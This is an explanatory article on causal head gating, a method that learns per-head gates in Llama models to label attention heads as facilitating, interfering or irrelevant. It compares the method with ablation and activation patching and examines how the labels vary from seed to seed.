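# Causal Head Gating: Learning Which Attention Heads Help, Hinder or Do Not Matter

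## How attention heads were studied before 2025

Causal head gating (CHG) is a method for finding which attention heads help a language model with a given task, which hinder it and which make no difference. Attention heads are parallel units that move information between positions in the model's text. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a gate for each head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. Before CHG, researchers had already switched heads off to see what happens and had learned from data which heads to switch off.

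### What an attention head computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the token that follows in the training text, usually by minimizing the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The NLL is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the correct text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The NLL can also measure how well a model performs a task, since one can pose any task with a written answer as a prompt followed by the correct answer.

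A prompt can describe a task in words or only give examples of it, such as ten words paired with their opposites, followed by an eleventh word alone. A model that supplies the eleventh word's opposite has inferred the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position carries a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from a feed-forward network (MLP) that works on every position separately. Only the heads carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax over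 the comparisons gives weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked in matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a key:

head output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

An attention layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the products. Each head therefore adds a separate term to the residual stream, and an experimenter can scale or delete one head's term without changing those of the other heads in the layer. According to *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), most modern large models let groups of heads share keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and output, so the same experiments remain possible.

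### Deleting heads, and learning which to delete

An obvious way to study a head is to remove it and measure how the model's performance changes, which researchers call ablation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed one head at a time by changing its mask from 1 to 0. They tested an English-to-French translation model and BERT, a text encoder that they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, has 96 heads. Only 8 of them changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations.

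Michel and colleagues also tested how many heads they could remove at once. They ranked the heads by how strongly the loss responded to a small change in the mask, then removed the lowest-ranked heads first. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when more were removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let gradient descent choose the heads, and CHG inherits their device. They multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ just before the output matrix. The gate belongs to the head and does not depend on the sentence. Ideally they would have penalised the number of gates that differ from zero, but a count moves in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. So they made each gate a random variable and sampled it afresh for every batch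 of training data, from a distribution between 0 and 1 that puts some of its probability exactly on 0 and some exactly on 1. The chance that a gate differs from zero does change smoothly with the parameters of its distribution, and the sum of those chances can stand in for the count:

loss = translation loss + λ · Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates. Voita and colleagues added the penalty to a fully trained model and continued training the gates together with the encoder's weights. They held the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the functions of pruned heads. By the end, each gate was almost certain to be open or almost certain to be closed, and they could remove the closed heads. On a standard English–Russian benchmark, they pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point score of overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, they could keep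 only 4 of the 48 heads and stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score. The last heads to be pruned were mostly ones with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

This figure is not directly comparable to the much lower 20% that Michel and colleagues reported. Michel and colleagues pruned every kind of attention in the translation model and never retrained it. Voita and colleagues got their main results by pruning only encoder self-attention, which turned out to be the kind the model needed least, and they let the remaining weights adapt. During pruning, some of the remaining heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track syntax as well. This adaptation is useful for compression, but it makes it harder to tell what the heads did in the original model.

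Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found it hard to tune λ to keep a chosen number of heads. They had the user fix that number, K, and set the gates with a smooth approximation to picking the K highest-scoring heads. BERT kept about 80% accuracy on a sentence-inference task after their method removed more than 90% of its heads. One version learns only the scores and leaves the trained weights unchanged, which makes it the method in this literature most similar to CHG.

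De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, learned gates over input tokens and hidden states instead of heads. They also warned that, with any such method, a component that can be dropped may still be one the model used. For example, a model might count the 8s and 1s in a sequence to decide whether there are more 8s. A single 8 is enough to produce the answer "yes", so a search for the smallest sufficient input keeps one 8 and discards the other digits, even though the model counted them.

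De Cao and colleagues replaced whatever a closed gate removed with a learned vector, because they suspected that a vector of zeros might still carry information. Zeroing a head's output raises the same concern. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeroing heads, perhaps because later parts of a model rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, which inserts the head's average output over a reference set of texts and so removes only what varies from text to text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used resample ablation, which inserts the same head's output on another text. The range of methods has changed little since then. The review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, covers zero ablation,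 mean ablation and learned pruning.

### Activation patching

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it matters for. Activation patching helps identify this by running the model on two prompts that differ in one feature and copying a head's output from one run into the other. The standard example comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues scored the model by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

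1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Write an altered prompt with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".
3. Run the model on the altered prompt and save the head's output.
4. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
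5. Record the new logit difference. The change is the head's effect.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer variant, path patching, which sends the copied output only along chosen routes through the model. Patching three late heads along the direct route to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, because those heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Working backwards from the name movers, Wang and colleagues found heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name and heads that detect the repetition, for a total of 26 heads. A set of components that together suffice for a task is called a circuit. This one kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it.

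The five steps break a good run, which tests whether a head is necessary. The reverse test pastes the head's clean output into the run on the altered prompt to see whether the correct answer comes back, which tests whether the head is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction noising and the second denoising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose heads A and B both feed a third component. If that component needs both inputs, breaking either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either input is enough, breaking one has no effect, but restoring either brings the answer back. Noising therefore misses redundant heads, yet it remains the common choice. It is the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during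 training. Tan and colleagues also describe activation patching as noising, and take a large drop in the logit difference as a sign that a head is indispensable.

The altered prompt also determines what a patching experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that handle the language. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or how the prompt is altered can change the conclusions, and recommends swapping tokens rather than adding random noise to the input.

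### Where these methods fell short

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once in the indirect-object study, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, took over. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours spare capacity. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues saw one attention layer compensate for the loss of another in models trained without dropout.

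Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Compensation was widespread but erratic. It was incomplete on average, though on some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the indirect-object task to the two heads that lower the correct name's score. Rushing and Nanda trace perhaps 30% of the compensation they measured to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream. If a deleted head's output pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, removing it shrinks the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

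A small effect from ablating one head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical to any test that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. In their run of the indirect-object task, removing the three name movers cut a margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the backups as well cut it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

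Many of these components may already be active before ablation, rather than dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating components counteract a signal in the untouched model, in proportion to its strength, and that ablation only removes this opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit fit this pattern. On either account, one head's ablation score depends on what the other heads do.

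Zeroing a head can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. In one small model, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been increasing it. No later head or MLP could have responded, so the rescaling alone was responsible. Mean ablation and patching stay closer to normal activity, but Kadem and Zheng note that the field still has no principled way to tell when a departure from normal activity invalidates a result. They also note that these methods need separate runs for every head, which becomes impractical in models with thousands of heads.

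*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports compensation in a model whose heads stay active but have their weights rounded to 4 bits, so the effect is not just an artefact of zeroing heads.

Patching is limited because researchers must first guess what the heads might be doing and then write pairs of prompts that differ only in that respect. This works for names in a fixed sentence, and it had also located heads that encode which task a prompt demonstrates and heads that handle abstract symbols. Nam and colleagues, who call this family of tests causal mediation analysis, argue that it does not extend to open-ended tasks. Their example is a pair of competition mathematics problems, one about an infinite sum of cosines and the other about the complex roots of a quadratic. No shared template fits both, and a model often does best on such problems by writing out many steps, which leaves no single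 answer token to compare. Pruning studies had used learned gates, which need no prompt pairs, but mostly on small, purpose-built transformers and BERT-like encoders. Nam and colleagues found little such work on modern generative models such as Llama 3.

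## How causal head gating fits gates and labels heads

### An exact method for small networks

Four of CHG's six authors also developed a way to sort the units of a network by testing every combination of deletions. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a small feed-forward network that predicts the features of 350 animals. The network's input is an animal and a task, which is one of 36 kinds of feature, such as the animal's behaviour or the places where people find it. A layer of 24 units represents the task and steers the rest of the network towards the relevant features. The researchers measured how well the network performed each task under every mask, meaning each of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways to switch these units on and off. Their measure, p, combines the share of true features that the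 network predicts with the share of false ones that it rejects.

Ordinary ablation starts from a mask and measures performance. Nam, Campbell and colleagues used Bayes' rule to go the other way, and calculated which masks are likely given that the network succeeds. They treated all masks as equally likely beforehand and weighted each one by the odds of success, p/(1 − p). Weighting by p itself would barely separate good masks from bad ones, since a mask with 95% performance would count only 1.9 times as much as one with 50%. With odds it counts 19 times as much. Summing over the masks gives the probability that a particular unit is on when the network succeeds:

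- If the probability is near 1, the task needs the unit.
- If it is near 0, the unit interferes with the task.
- If it is near 0.5, the unit is irrelevant, because the network succeeds about equally often with and without it.

Many units that were strongly active on a task mattered little for it, so activity alone is a poor guide to importance. The exact calculation took nearly 100 GPU-hours for this one small layer, and every extra unit doubles the number of masks. A learned sampler closely but not exactly matched the exact answer with about 1% of the computing. It becomes harder to train as the number of units grows, and Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the CHG paper, has 1,024 attention heads.

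CHG uses gradient descent to find one good setting of all the gates at once, instead of the full distribution over masks. This takes little compute, but a single setting has no equivalent of the 0.5 that marks an irrelevant unit. CHG recovers that information by fitting the gates more than once.

### The gate and the loss

The gate acts at the point that Voita and colleagues chose for theirs, on a head's output just before the output matrix. For head h in layer ℓ,

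gated output = Gₗₕ · head output

Halving the gate halves the term that the head adds to the residual stream. A gate of 0 is equivalent to zero ablation, which can make a head look necessary only because later layers rely on its average output. Since a gate cannot exceed 1, CHG can weaken a head but not amplify it.

Nam and colleagues freeze the model's weights and learn only one number per head, which makes 512 for Llama 3.2 1B and 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gates are ordinary numbers, not random variables like those of Voita and colleagues. Each gate G is the sigmoid of an unbounded logit z, so G = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A logit of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, and logits of 3.9 and −3.9 give gates of about 0.98 and 0.02.

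Gradient descent then adjusts the logits to minimise

loss = NLL − λ · Σ clip(z)

where the sum runs over all heads and clip(z) equals z within a fixed range and stays constant outside it. The NLL covers only the target text that follows each prompt. This may be one word or a whole worked solution, so CHG can handle the competition mathematics that defeats prompt pairs. It also means that the choice of target defines the task. The software that accompanies the paper, described on PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)* page in the public index of Python packages, has a mask for choosing which tokens count. For a pattern-completion task the recommended choice is the final token alone, and for a prompt with worked examples it is the answer but not the examples.

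The second term pushes slightly on all the gates. A positive λ favors large logits and pushes gates towards 1, while a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues call the term L1 regularization, but an L1 penalty normally sums absolute values. This term sums the signed logits, so it can push in either direction. Clipping stops the push once a logit leaves the range, so the NLL remains the dominant term.

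### Why one fit is not enough

Suppose λ is 0 and a head's gate ends up at 0.97. The task may need the head, in which case the NLL has pushed the gate up and would push it back if it fell. Or the head may have no effect on the task, so the NLL doesn't consistently push the gate in either direction, and the gate stays roughly where it started or drifts. The final value alone can't distinguish these cases. A low gate is also ambiguous, because the head could be harmful or could have no effect and a gate that started low.

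Adding a sparsity penalty, as the pruning studies did, resolves only half of this. Under pressure towards 0, a high gate does indicate that the task needs the head, but a low one can still belong to either a harmful or a harmless head. Pressure towards 1 has the opposite blind spot. Nam and colleagues therefore use both:

1. Fit the gates with λ = 0, so that only the NLL moves them.
2. Copy the result and continue fitting with λ > 0. The final values are the retention gates, G+.
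3. Return to the result of the first step and continue fitting with λ < 0. The final values are the removal gates, G−.

A head that helps should keep a high gate in both of the later fits, and a head that hurts should keep a low one. An irrelevant head's gate moves in whichever direction the fit pushes it, up in one and down in the other. This difference identifies irrelevant heads, as the 0.5 does in the Bayesian method.

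The shared first fit matters because models often contain several sets of heads that can do the same job. Two fits from separate random starts could settle on different sets, so a head could have a high gate in one and a low gate in the other for reasons unrelated to the pressure. The shared start reduces this risk, although the fits can still diverge later.

### What counts as irrelevant

How much does a head have to matter before it stops counting as irrelevant? Nam and colleagues do not work this out, but the answer follows from their loss. A small change in z changes the gate by G(1 − G) times as much, so within the clipping range the slope of the loss with respect to one gate logit is

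G(1 − G) · ∂NLL/∂G − λ

Gradient descent moves the logit against this slope. λ determines which way the gate moves whenever the first term is smaller than λ in size, including when the head has no effect on the NLL and the term is zero. "Irrelevant" in CHG therefore means that a head's effect on the NLL is weaker than the pressure from λ, not that it is zero. A stronger pressure makes more heads irrelevant.

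Suppose, as a simplified case, that opening a head's gate from 0 to 1 lowers the NLL by b at a steady rate while the other gates stay fixed. In the removal fit, the NLL's upward push on the gate exceeds the downward pressure |λ| only where b · G(1 − G) > |λ|. Since G(1 − G) peaks at 0.25 when G = 0.5, the gate of any head with b below 4|λ| falls to the bottom of the clipping range. With |λ| = 0.15, the threshold is b = 0.6, so the gate of a head with b = 0.5 closes even though removing the head would raise the NLL by 0.5.

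Above the cut-off, the outcome depends on where the gate starts. For b = 2 and |λ| = 0.15, the two forces balance at gates of about 0.92 and 0.08. A gate that starts above 0.08 settles at 0.92, and the head correctly counts as facilitating. A gate that starts below 0.08 continues to fall, because G(1 − G) is so small there that the NLL barely moves the logit. Likewise, in the retention fit, a harmful head's gate stays open if it starts too close to 1. The first fit therefore has to bring each gate to the correct side before the pressure begins, or the head can get the wrong label.

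In a real fit, b also changes as the other gates move. If two heads can each do the same job, neither matters much while the other is open. Once the removal fit starts to close one, the other's b rises and its gate can stay open. CHG can therefore detect that one of the two heads is needed when single-head ablation would miss it. However, the head it labels facilitating may depend on the random start, and so vary between seeds.

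### Settings in practice

Nam and colleagues' paper gives no values for λ, the clipping range or the number of updates. An example on the PyPI page uses a regularization weight of 0.15, with 500 updates for the unregularized fit and another 500 with regularization. It fits 10 sets of gates, matching the 10 seeds the paper uses for each combination of model and dataset. The functions that list necessary and sufficient heads count a gate as high if its value is at least 0.5.

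One guide to the clipping range is *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses CHG to find heads behind overconfident errors and clips the logits at −4 and 4. These limits correspond to gates of 0.018 and 0.982, about where a completely irrelevant head should end up in the two fits. At both limits, G(1 − G) is about 0.018, so in the simplified case above, a helpful head can recover from any starting point only if its b is more than about 57 times the pressure. If b is between 4 and 57 times the pressure, whether the head recovers depends on where it starts.

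A weight such as 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing how the loss is scaled. The published formula sums the logits of all heads, so the full λ applies to each head. Ren and colleagues divide that sum by the number of heads. With their weight of 0.1 and the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the effective weight per head is only about 0.0001, and the cut-off for b falls from 0.4 to about 0.0004. The published formula also sums the NLL over the whole dataset, whereas Ren and colleagues average it over tokens. The same λ can therefore set very different thresholds for irrelevance in two studies, and their shares of "irrelevant" heads are comparable only if the scaling matches.

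The sign of λ is also easy to get wrong. In the paper a positive λ pushes gates towards 1, but on the PyPI page the stage called "positive L1" pushes them towards 0. Ren and colleagues mix the two conventions. They describe λ = +0.1 as the setting that suppresses heads, but their formula subtracts λ times the average logit, so a positive λ rewards larger gates. Code that followed the formula would swap the retention and removal gates. The safest check is whether the retention gates, averaged across all heads, are higher than the removal gates.

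### Turning two gates into three scores

Nam and colleagues give each head three scores between 0 and 1:

- facilitation = G−, because a gate that stays open under pressure to close belongs to a head the task needs
- interference = 1 − G+, because a gate that stays closed under pressure to open belongs to a head that does harm
- irrelevance = G+ · (1 − G−), which is high only if the gate opens under one pressure and closes under the other

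Three invented heads show how the scores behave:

| Head | G+ | G− | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.049 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.049 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.931 |

Head A is facilitating, head B interfering and head C irrelevant. The scores are graded, so a head with intermediate gate values can lack a clear role. For example, if G+ = 0.6 and G− = 0.4, facilitation and interference are both 0.4 and irrelevance is 0.36.

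The paper's running text misprints the formula for irrelevance as G− · (1 − G+). Its table gives the correct formula, G+ · (1 − G−), which is the one used above. The misprinted formula gives 0.019 for heads A and B and 0.0012 for head C, so the one irrelevant head would get the lowest irrelevance score of the three.

The misprinted quantity does measure something, as adding up the three correct scores shows:

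G− + (1 − G+) + G+(1 − G−) = 1 + G−(1 − G+)

The scores can sum to more than 1, so they are not exclusive shares of a whole. The excess over 1 equals the misprinted quantity. It is large only when G+ is low and G− is high, that is, when the gate closed under pressure to open and opened under pressure to close. Such a head scores high on both facilitation and interference, and none of the three roles fits it.

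Nam and colleagues note that G+ and G− "do, albeit rarely, diverge", and suggest that richer interactions between heads may be responsible. They presumably mean this contradictory case, since the gates of every irrelevant head diverge by design. The backup heads of the indirect-object study could be one cause. A backup head might help in the removal fit, where the heads it replaces have closed, but interfere in the retention fit, where they are all open. A high value of G−(1 − G+) is therefore a warning that a head's role depends on which others are active.

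### A second labelling rule

In the software, the removal gates are the "necessary" mask and the retention gates are the "sufficient" mask. A high gate in the sufficient mask means only that the head can stay without doing noticeable harm, so every irrelevant head has one. This differs from activation patching, where a sufficient head is one whose clean output can restore the correct answer. CHG's fitting never tests how well a head reproduces the behaviour alone, because all the gates act together, although Ren and colleagues at one point describe the sufficient score as measuring this.

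More seriously, the PyPI page's rule for turning the masks into labels contradicts the paper. Ren and colleagues use the PyPI rule with a threshold of 0.5, even though they describe the paper's rule earlier in their own text.

| Removal gate G− (necessary) | Retention gate G+ (sufficient) | Nam and colleagues | PyPI | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating | Facilitating | Facilitating |
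| Low | High | Irrelevant | Interfering | Interfering |
| Low | Low | Interfering | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| High | Low | No role | Not listed | Irrelevant |

Head C has G+ = 0.97 and G− = 0.04, so it is irrelevant under the paper's rule and interfering under the other rule. The way the gates are fitted supports the paper's label. If head C did appreciable harm, minimizing the NLL would have kept its gate low in the retention fit, but a small push was enough to open it. Head B's gate did stay shut despite that push, yet the other rule labels head B irrelevant.

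A user who deletes "interfering" heads under the second rule removes heads that make little difference and leaves the harmful ones in place. Ren and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their main method pools interfering and irrelevant heads into one "non-facilitating" group, but they also test a variant that removes only the heads they label interfering. The choice of rule doesn't change the gates, so a user can recompute the paper's three scores from saved values of G+ and G−.

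## How the labels compare with ablation and activation patching

### Switching labelled heads on and off

If CHG's labels are right, removing facilitating heads should make a model worse at the task, removing interfering heads should make it better, and removing irrelevant heads should change little. Nam and colleagues tested this on four models from Meta's Llama 3 family (sizes in billions of parameters): Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of the 3B model tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were mathematics problems with worked solutions, syntax questions and common-sense questions. For each of the 12 model-task pairs, they fitted gates from 10 random starting points (seeds).

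They then ranked the heads by each of the three scores. Starting from the retention gates G+, they set the gates of the top-ranked heads to 1, then to 0, and compared the log-probability of the correct text, using increasingly large groups of up to 50 heads. Closing the facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, and closing the irrelevant heads left it almost unchanged. Closing the interfering heads raised it until there were no more interfering heads in the ranking.

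The other gates stayed at their fitted values throughout, so the check covers only the setting that produced the labels. This makes part of the result nearly automatic. The gates were fitted to make the correct text likely, so moving one far from its fitted value will usually do harm. Opening an interfering head does this because its fitted gate is near 0. The results for the other two roles are more informative. G+ leaves the irrelevant heads open, and the retention fit doesn't guarantee that 50 of them can be closed at once without loss. G+ also leaves open many heads that could replace a facilitating one, yet closing the facilitating heads still did damage.

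A harder test would delete the same heads from the unmodified model, both one at a time and in groups. A drop in performance after deleting 50 heads together does not show that each head has the right label.

### How many heads have each role

Nam and colleagues counted a head as having a role if its score for that role was at least 0.5:

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | All other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
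| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 11.4% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 8.4% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the first two. It covers heads that only interfere and heads whose scores are all below 0.5.

Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs more heads because it is more complex and involves several steps. Longer answers could also contribute. The NLL is summed over tokens, so a head with the same small effect on each token has a larger total effect on a worked solution than on a short answer. If λ was the same for all three tasks, fewer heads would fall below the threshold for irrelevance for mathematics.

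A mathematics dataset may also mix several kinds of problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of one task, and that pooling the examples can merge these mechanisms into a single circuit. CHG fits one set of gates to a whole dataset, so a head that matters for only some of the problems can still count as facilitating.

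The four models gave similar results. Nam and colleagues correlated every pair of models for each task and each score, which makes 54 comparisons. The average correlation was 99.2% and the lowest was 94.92%. These correlations cannot mean that the same heads do the same jobs in every model, because only the two 3B models have matching heads. The other five pairs have no head-by-head correspondence to correlate. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, while *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672, for Llama 3.2 3B.

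Nam and colleagues present the correlations as evidence that the distribution of scores is similar, so they probably compared sorted scores or cumulative curves. Such correlations are almost always high, because both lists rise from low to high. Suppose one model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another's are half exactly 0 and half exactly 1. The sorted scores would still have a correlation of 87%. The 99.2% correlation therefore suggests that the models have similar proportions of heads in each role, but it gives no information about which heads those are.

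### Different seeds pick different heads

Within a single model, the labels depend heavily on the seed. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all 10 seeds | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all 10 seeds | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
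| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

For syntax, only about 5 to 14 heads per model facilitate in every seed, but which heads facilitate is still far from random. If a random 25.6% of heads facilitated in each seed, about 95% of heads would facilitate at least once, and practically none would facilitate in all ten seeds.

Redundancy can produce this pattern. Suppose that heads A and B can each do the same job, and that the NLL rises by 2 only if both are missing. The methods then disagree about them:

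| Test | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head from the intact model | No effect | No effect |
| Restore one head in a run where both are broken | Restores the answer | Restores the answer |
| Removal gates, first seed | Stays open | Closes |
| Removal gates, second seed | Closes | Stays open |

The first two rows reflect the difference that Heimersheim and Nanda describe between breaking a good run and restoring a broken one.

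The removal fit keeps one of the two because equal gates are unstable. The benefit of opening A is 2 · (1 − G_B), where G_B is B's gate. If B's gate is slightly higher than A's, opening A helps slightly less than opening B, so the pressure towards 0 lowers A's gate more. Opening B then helps even more, and the gap between the gates widens. With a pressure of 0.15, A's gate closes and B's stays open. A different starting point can reverse the outcome.

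Neither head does any harm, so both gates open in the retention fit. The head that the removal fit kept is labelled facilitating, and the other is labelled irrelevant. Over many seeds, each head is labelled facilitating in at least one run, but not in every run.

### Do the heads change roles, or does the fit choose among equals?

Nam and colleagues conclude that heads may have no fixed roles. In their view, heads belong to a flexible set of overlapping circuits, and what a head does depends on which others are active. The two-head example suggests a more modest reading, because A and B do the same thing in every run and only which one the fit selects varies.

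The paper's own figures show that this second reading cannot be the whole explanation. In Llama 3.2 1B, 72.1% of heads facilitate syntax in at least one seed and 57.2% interfere in at least one. These sum to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of heads must be in both groups. The same calculation gives minimum overlaps of 19% to 29% in the other three models. A spare head is harmless, so its gate should open in the retention fit and the head should count as irrelevant, not interfering. Some heads may help alongside one set of heads and do harm alongside another. Some retention fits may also have ended before the pressure had opened every harmless gate. Longer fits would help distinguish these explanations.

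Other research gives good reason to expect many interchangeable circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate circuit. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same in GPT-2 with learned masks much like CHG's, though their masks cover the connections between components. They searched for sets of connections that could perform the indirect-object task (choosing "Mary" over "John") with all other connections set to zero. With a penalty on overlap, they found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both reached 100% accuracy. The two shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either set. Even without the penalty, 20 runs from random starts produced sets with an average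 accuracy of 99.95%, and only 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in any set appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues argue that these alternatives are active during normal use, unlike backup heads, which respond only after damage. Their results may overstate the variation among heads, since two different connections can run through the same head.

They also found that the loss affects how much the runs agree. They tried another method, Edge Pruning, with a loss that rewards only task performance and with one that rewards matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6.4% with the task loss and 34% with the matching loss. CHG's NLL depends only on the probability of the correct text, so part of its variation between seeds may come from the choice of loss.

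Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence of arbitrary choices in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens from five models in Pythia, a family of open research models. They varied how common the tokens were and ran the search three times for each condition. The circuits differed in structure but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. They argue that pruning has to keep some redundant connections and remove others, and that small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps.

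Unlike Chen and colleagues, they found a substantial common core. In every model above the smallest size, the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. They recommend keeping the connections that most runs select, but this could fail with CHG. If heads A and B are each kept in half of the runs, a strict majority rule discards both, and the model loses the function they share. Anyone who builds a circuit from several CHG fits should therefore test the combined circuit.

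The amount of redundancy also depends on the input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took groups of 12 neurons that could change a model's answer to a two-step question, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" in a question about *The Lion King*, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Two separate subsets could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had preferred the correct answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the finding is tentative.

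Redundancy could plausibly explain why the syntax labels in particular are unstable. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four GPT-2 heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend to "window" instead. They then measured which noun the model treated as the subject, on a scale from 0 ("window") to 1 ("woman"). The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be elsewhere in the model, or that the heads' attention patterns are left over from an earlier stage of training.

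Other methods can give much more stable rankings. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, removed each of the 336 heads of a small Qwen model in turn and measured how well the model followed a prompt that contradicted a memorised fact. They repeated this in several further-trained versions of the model, and each version shared at least seven of its eight most important heads with the original. This is compatible with CHG's results, because a model can have a few irreplaceable heads and many interchangeable ones. Single-head ablation has no random start, and it favours heads that the rest of the model cannot replace.

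Even a stable head may not be specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits made of heads and MLPs largely recurred across examples. But with one of their two methods, deleting a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting other tasks' circuits. The heads that facilitate in all ten CHG fits might likewise be needed for almost any task.

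Training a mask can also produce a solution that the intact model does not use. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that this can happen when closed gates insert zeros or averages. Their gates instead blend a component's normal output with its output on an altered prompt, which keeps the model closer to normal activity but brings back the need for prompt pairs. A set of heads that is sufficient under CHG's gates may therefore not be the set the model normally relies on.

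### Do heads found by patching also score highly?

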